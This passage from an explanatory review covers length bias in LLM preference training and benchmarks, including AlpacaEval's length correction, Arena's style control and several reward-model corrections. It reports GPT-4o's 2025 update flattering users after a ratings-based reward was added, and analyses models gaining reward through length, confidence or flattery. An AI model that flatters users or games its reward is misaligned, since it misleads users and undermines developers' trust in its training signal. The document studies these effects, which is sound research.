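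OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 25, 2025 is better evidence about rewards, though not about length. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the update, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

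Here OpenAI itself named the reward as a likely cause, which outsiders could only have guessed from the model's replies. But it had made several changes at once and did not say how much each had contributed. Its statement supports the claim that optimising for users' approval can change a model's manner in ways the developer doesn't want, but not that such training always lengthens answers.

The cause of long replies is less certain in more recent releases. When OpenAI promised fewer overly long replies from GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it didn't say whether preference training, example answers or a product decision had produced the earlier ones. The promise also shows that a developer can deliberately change length between releases, so shorter answers after that date wouldn't be evidence that users' preferences had changed.

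## Whether corrections for length remove a bias or remove quality

Researchers try to subtract the influence of length when they rank models, and developers do the same to the reward in training, so that a model can't score higher just by writing more. This correction removes a bias if raters like length for its own sake, but if they like what the extra words contain, it removes part of the quality they were rewarding.

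### Comparing models at equal length

AlpacaEval, the test whose 805 requests Hu and colleagues used, ranks models by how often a GPT-4 judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed competitor. Its designers did not correct for length at first, because people in their data also tended to prefer longer answers. But Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that a one-line instruction about length could greatly change a model's win rate. The competitor was GPT-4 Turbo, so GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers have a win rate of 50%. Its win rate rose to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when it was told to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information.

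Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the judge would prefer if a model's answers had the same length as the competitor's. They estimated this by fitting a formula to the judge's decisions:

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\,\tanh\frac{L_m-L_b}{s}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ are the strengths of the model and the competitor, $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of their answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length. The weight $\phi$ measures how much length matters. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The last term accounts for the difficulty of request $x$. The researchers then set the length term to zero and averaged the model's predicted chance of winning across all requests.

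| Model | Concise | No instruction | Detailed | Concise, corrected | No instruction, corrected | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |

The correction removed most of the swing for GPT-4 Turbo and nearly all of it for Mixtral. Dubois and colleagues consider this a success because they want a measure that an instruction about length can't change. But an instruction to give more detail also changes what an answer contains, so a measure unaffected by that instruction would have to ignore some information. After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers still scored 8 points lower than its ordinary ones. They may have left out something useful, or the correction may have removed only part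 of the judge's bias.

The corrected ranking also agreed better with Arena's, with the rank correlation across 38 models rising from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena's ranking at the time still reflected any preference its visitors had for longer answers. The better agreement therefore suggests that GPT-4 gave length more weight than people did, but it doesn't suggest that length should have no weight.

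Estimating a result at equal length also means guessing how a model would score with answers it never wrote. Dubois and colleagues tested this by cutting most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the competitor's and about as long. The damaged answers had a win rate of 3.7%. A simple version of the correction treated the losses as an effect of short length and raised the figure to 25.9%. The researchers added a safeguard that makes the formula attribute poor results to the model before length, which lowered the figure to 12.2%.

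### The same votes with two explanations

Holding length equal can also remove real differences in quality from a comparison. For example, suppose model A averages six useful facts in 300 words and model B averages three in 150. Answers vary in length from question to question, but both models always use 50 words per fact. Voters judge answers only by how many useful facts they contain, and each extra fact raises an answer's Bradley–Terry score by 0.5. Model A's score is typically 1.5 higher, and it wins 82% of the time.

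A researcher who has only the votes and the word counts adds length to the formula. A fact takes 50 words, so a weight of 0.5 per fact is the same as 0.01 per word. The formula explains every vote with a length weight of 0.01 and gives the two models equal strength. It predicts that each model would win half the time at equal length, so it no longer shows A's real advantage.

Suppose instead that the two models always give the same facts, that A's extra words are all repetition, and that each extra word raises voters' preference for an answer by 0.01. The votes and the corrected result are the same as before, but this time the correction has removed a bias. No amount of data on votes and lengths can distinguish the two cases, because the difference is in what the words contain.

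The correction doesn't remove every kind of quality. If model C always fits two more facts than its rivals into the same number of words, it keeps a lead of 1 and wins 73% of comparisons at equal length. A length-corrected ranking is therefore a useful measure of how well a model uses a given number of words, but a user who needs all six facts is still better off with A than with B.

### Style control on Arena

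Arena's operators applied a similar correction to human votes. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, they added four features to the Bradley–Terry formula they use for ranking, namely length and the number of headings, lists and bold passages. They divided the difference between the two answers on each feature by the sum. For answers of 20 and 40 tokens this gives 0.33, but for 500 and 520 it gives only 0.02, so 20 extra tokens count for more when the answers are short. They then put the four features on a common scale and estimated these weights:

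| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Length had by far the largest weight. If two models are equally strong, an answer one unit longer on the common scale wins about 56% of the time, while one with an extra unit of lists wins only 50.8% of the time. Lists seemed to matter more when the formula left out length, because answers with lists also tend to be longer. The small weights don't show that layout makes no difference, because they are averages over all votes, and headings that help could cancel out headings that get in the way.

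After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Grok-2-mini may have won votes by padding its answers, or by covering more in them. LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis can't tell which, because length may go along with "substantive quality". It gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation could make an answer both longer and better. It planned randomised trials to measure the effect of length directly. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to votes on Compar:IA, a French site like Arena, and its regression has the same limitation.

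LMSYS calls length a confounder, meaning something that influences both the supposed cause and its effect. Dubois and colleagues call it a mediator, meaning a step between cause and effect. Mediator is the better description here, because the model determines the length of its answer and the voter then reacts to it. Statisticians usually want to remove a confounder's influence, but removing a mediator's influence makes sense only if the model shouldn't get credit for what it achieves through length, which is the point in dispute.

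### Reward models that correct too much

Early corrections in training tried to remove the influence of length altogether. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) described length as a confounding factor that hides what people really want, and its method made rewards more uniform across lengths.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that such methods go too far because the right influence of length depends on the question. A request to explain something "like I'm five" calls for a fuller answer, they say, than a question about what makes garlic spicy. Their reward model therefore has three parts. One produces a quality score, which training pushes to be uncorrelated with length. Another produces a length score, which training pushes to follow length closely. The third reads only the question and decides how much the length score should count:

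$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+p(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

Here $q$ is the quality score, $\ell$ is the length score and $p$ is the weight that depends on the question. They compared this reward model with an uncorrected one and two earlier corrections. The first, balancing, adjusts the training data so that the chosen answer is longer by a given amount as often as it is shorter by that amount. The second, called Odin, learns separate scores for quality and length and throws the length score away. The table shows how each did on WebGPT, the collection of human choices that Singhal and colleagues also used:

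| Reward model | Agrees with raters | Correlation of score with length | Wrong when raters chose the shorter answer | Wrong when raters chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| Odin | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Adjusted to the question | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

The two earlier corrections made the reward model agree less with raters overall. They also more than doubled its failure rate, from 19.5% to about 45%, on what Bu and colleagues call length-sensitive data. Bu and colleagues counted a pair as length-sensitive if the raters had chosen the longer answer, whether or not the question needed a long one. A reward model that always picked the longer answer would never fail on those pairs, and any reward model that gives length less weight will tend to fail on more of them,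 so part of the increase follows from the definition.

The drop in overall agreement doesn't follow from the definition in the same way, but it has two possible explanations. The corrected reward models may measure quality less well, or they may reproduce less of the raters' bias. Singhal and colleagues found that always choosing the longer answer would match the raters on about 56% of WebGPT pairs, only slightly less often than Odin did. If length swayed the raters on some of those pairs, a reward model that measures quality better could still agree with them less often.

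Bu and colleagues also trained language models on the different rewards and had GPT-4o compare the results. The model trained on the adjusted reward averaged 228 tokens, against 261 for the one trained on the uncorrected reward, and won 37% of comparisons while losing 28%. A bias towards length in the judge can't explain why the shorter answers won, so this result is better evidence for the method than the failure rates are. Balancing cut the average to 125 tokens, shorter than before any preference training, and that model won 25% and lost 45%. GPT-4o may have marked those short answers down unfairly, or the answers may have left too much out.

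The adjusted reward model did not always beat the uncorrected one. On technical questions from Stack, it agreed with raters 59.1% of the time, compared with 60.7% for the uncorrected model. The adjusted models were also slightly behind when built from two other language models, though they always did better than the earlier corrections.

### Separating length requests from quality

Bu and colleagues' reward model estimates from the question how much length matters, but users sometimes state the length they want. Cai, Zhu and colleagues train a reward model to distinguish what people prefer in an answer's meaning from what they require of its length (*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026). They add examples to the training data and use the result both to train reward models and in a version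 of DPO. They had found that trained language models often fail to follow explicit instructions about length, and they report improvement on this as well as on length bias.

This avoids a side effect of removing length altogether. If a user asks for 500 words, a reward model that can't take length into account can't recognize that a 500-word answer meets the request and a 100-word one doesn't. But most users don't state a length, so developers still need a way to judge when extra words are worth including.

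In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) use only the quality score to determine whether training makes an answer more or less likely. In the training they study, a language model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If developers subtract a length penalty from the scores before computing the advantages, they can change which answers have a positive advantage and which have a negative one.

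The table gives an example with four answers. The penalty takes off 0.1 for every 100 words:

| Words | Quality score | Advantage from quality | Advantage after a length penalty | Advantage with Weng and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.9 | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| 300 | 0.8 | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.17 |
| 200 | 0.6 | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 400 | 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

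With the penalty, training discourages the best answer and encourages one that is worse than average. Weng and colleagues prevent this by calculating the advantage from quality alone and then adding a bonus:

$$\tilde A_i=A_i+\lambda_g h_i$$

The term $h_i$ is above zero only for an answer that already has a positive advantage and is shorter than the average length of all such answers. That average is 500 words here, so only the 300-word answer qualifies. The strength $\lambda_g$ is larger when the good answers have similar scores and smaller when one is clearly better. The bonus of 0.07 in the table uses the strength settings from the paper's main experiment and assumes that $h_i$ is the fraction by which the answer is shorter than the average. The bonus can never make an answer with a below-average score more likely, or a good answer less likely just because it is long.

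Weng and colleagues tested the method on two language models. It made responses about 32% shorter than training on quality alone did, and kept 102.0% of the average improvement from that training for one model and 98.4% for the other. Two existing methods that add length to the reward kept between 68.3% and 75.5% at similar lengths. When Weng and colleagues replaced the changing strength with a fixed one, the first model kept only 82.0%, so protecting the direction was not enough by itself.

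These averages hide differences between tasks. Training on quality alone lowered the second model's instruction-following score from 53.0 to 40.1, and the new method lowered it to 39.0, but large gains in dialogue and creative writing outweighed this. The lengths also include the model's reasoning before it answers, so they don't show how much less a user has to read.

The quality score comes from a reward model or another language model. If that model overrates long answers, they will have positive advantages more often than they should, and the method never discourages answers with positive advantages. It can keep a length penalty from lowering the quality score, but it can't correct a bias in that score.

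### Tests that reward overcorrection

The way researchers test a correction can also make it look better than it is. *BiasReducer*, Liu and colleagues' method, changes only the last step of a reward model, which turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. The researchers first learn how seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and flattery, appear in that representation. For each new collection of answers, they then find which attributes affect the scores most and reduce the influence of those attributes.

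The version that combines several edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 32.8% to 50.8% on the Arena pairs in which people had chosen the shorter, plainer answer, and from 52.5% to 60.8% on the RM-Bench pairs in which the wrong answer is more elaborate. Neither test could reveal overcorrection, because a reward model that always gave the shorter answer the higher score would get every one of those Arena pairs right, and a preference for plain, short answers would also help on the RM-Bench pairs.

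Liu and colleagues guard against this in part by limiting how much an edit may reduce accuracy on ordinary preference data. They also trained two small language models, once with the original reward and once with the edited one, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the answers from 1 to 10. For one model, the edited reward led to shorter answers (285 words instead of 331) and a higher rating (4.53 instead of 4.29). For the other, answers shrank from 318 words to 291 and the rating hardly changed. These results are more convincing than the accuracy figures because they show how the edited reward changes the answers a model writes.

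### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that only the answers a model writes after training can show the effect of a correction. Features like length, confidence and flattery tend to be correlated. When a developer stops a model from earning reward through length, training may push it harder towards something else that earns reward, an effect they call reward bias substitution.

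They classify corrections by comparing a model trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original. They look at the change in true quality and at whether any other spurious feature (one that adds nothing to a prediction of quality) has changed:

| | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
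| Quality stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Quality falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The same method can also fall into different categories when developers calibrate it on different data, such as ratings from people or from a language model.

Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two causes of overcorrection. Developers may subtract too much, which they can fix by subtracting less. Or length may have reflected real quality, in which case a smaller correction won't generally solve the problem. Developers can investigate by applying the correction at several strengths. If half the correction raises quality and the full correction lowers it, they have probably subtracted too much. If even a small correction lowers quality, the longer answers probably contained something readers need.

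### Why a fixed test set isn't enough

Researchers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers that other models wrote earlier. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can distinguish between successful correction, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the researchers know the true quality of every answer in the set.

The formula for the exact solution of training, given earlier, helps explain the result. Suppose the original reward gives length a weight of $w$ and the correction removes it. If length and another feature $Z$ follow a joint normal distribution in the starting model's answers, and the reward is a weighted sum of such features, the correction changes the average of $Z$ by

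$$\Delta Z=-\frac{w}{\beta}\,\text{cov}(L,Z),$$

where $\text{cov}(L,Z)$ is the covariance of length and $Z$ in those answers. This covariance depends on how the starting model writes, which the fixed test set doesn't show. Let every feature have a variance of 1, and let $w/\beta=1$. Four starting models could then give four different results with the same reward model, correction and test set:

| Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
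|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Successful correction |
| −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | Contaminated success |
| +0.3 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 | Harmful substitution |
| +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the model's longer answers are better and less confident, perhaps because it uses the extra words to explain exceptions. Taking away the reward for length makes its answers shorter, worse and more confident.

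Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a fuller test is sufficient to determine which cell of the classification applies. Researchers train one model on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then measure the true quality of both models' answers along with every other spurious feature they care about. In practice, Lamparth and colleagues recommend either a short training run or best-of-$n$ sampling, with at least two starting models from different families. They think researchers should track at least length, confidence and flattery.

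They also recommend reporting how much the correction changes the spread of the scores. A correction that doubles every score keeps the ranking of answers the same but doubles the scores' influence on training for the same $\beta$. A test that only compares which answer scores higher can't detect this.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena avoid the first problem, because both compare answers that the trained models themselves wrote. But they give an overall result without showing whether confidence or flattery changed, so a model could score higher on both while becoming more overconfident.

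### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To demonstrate substitution, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, with a recent Skywork reward model. They subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens and repeated each run four times. The table compares the runs without a penalty with those that had the largest one:

| | No penalty | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|
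| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, did not change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training without a penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the change, not the training itself.

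Lamparth and colleagues suggest that length and confidence are linked because expressions of doubt take words. A model under pressure to be brief may drop them, which makes its answer sound more certain. The researchers also looked for a link between length and flattery, using 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter, perhaps because disagreement needs more explanation. But the length penalty did not change flattery by a statistically significant amount.

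The experiment shows that a length penalty can do serious harm, but the penalty it used was severe. At 8 points per 100 tokens, an answer gains 2.7 points by being 34 tokens shorter. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer would normally lead by that much only if 94% of raters preferred it. The researchers also chose the penalties in advance instead of measuring how much the reward model favoured length. It may not have favoured length at all, since Fein and colleagues found that a Skywork reward model of the same size penalised long correct solutions. The results therefore show the danger of crude penalties more than the effect of removing a length bias of known size.

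### What a correction has to show

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward bias and found that none gave enough evidence to show that its correction succeeded. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the fall appeared only in tests by Lamparth and colleagues. Another twelve reported that trained models had improved but did not measure the side effects they would need to check to rule out substitution. The other thirteen did not measure the quality of trained models' answers. Some of the 30 corrections may have worked well, but the published results are not enough to show it.

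The researchers tested two correction methods. One, published by Zeyu Huang and others in 2025, estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length, pooled over all requests, from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual requests, however, the four best reward models now gave longer answers lower scores, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. Length can therefore still affect the choice between two answers to the same request even when the pooled correlation is close to zero.

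The other method, by Fein and colleagues, finds the direction in a reward model's internal representation that corresponds to length and removes it. It still improved true quality for four of the five reward models tested. Fein and colleagues want length to make no difference when correctness is the same, so that extra words alone can't make a reward model prefer a wrong answer. This goal is narrower than making rewards independent of length.

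The radiator instructions show what this would require outside mathematics. One version gives all five steps in 100 words, a second gives the same five steps with 100 words of padding, and a third gives only four steps in 80 words. A reward model with a length bias scores the padded version highest. One that has overcorrected scores the incomplete version above the padded one. A test needs to compare the padded version with each of the other two, because a model with one fault could pass the comparison that detects the other.

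A correction that passes still has to work in training, for the reasons Lamparth and colleagues give. *BiasReducer* comes closer than most to meeting their standard. Liu and colleagues trained two models from different families and measured quality, length, unnecessary verbosity and flattery. However, their main results leave out stated confidence, the feature that changed most clearly under the length penalty.

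The hardest requirement to meet is a measure of quality that doesn't share the bias. If raters overvalue length, a good correction will look harmful when it is scored by agreement with them, as may have happened in Bu and colleagues' comparison. A judging model told to penalise padding could make a harmful correction look good. Where there is no answer key, researchers would have to measure what people can do with each trained model's answers, as in the proposed experiment with bank accounts.
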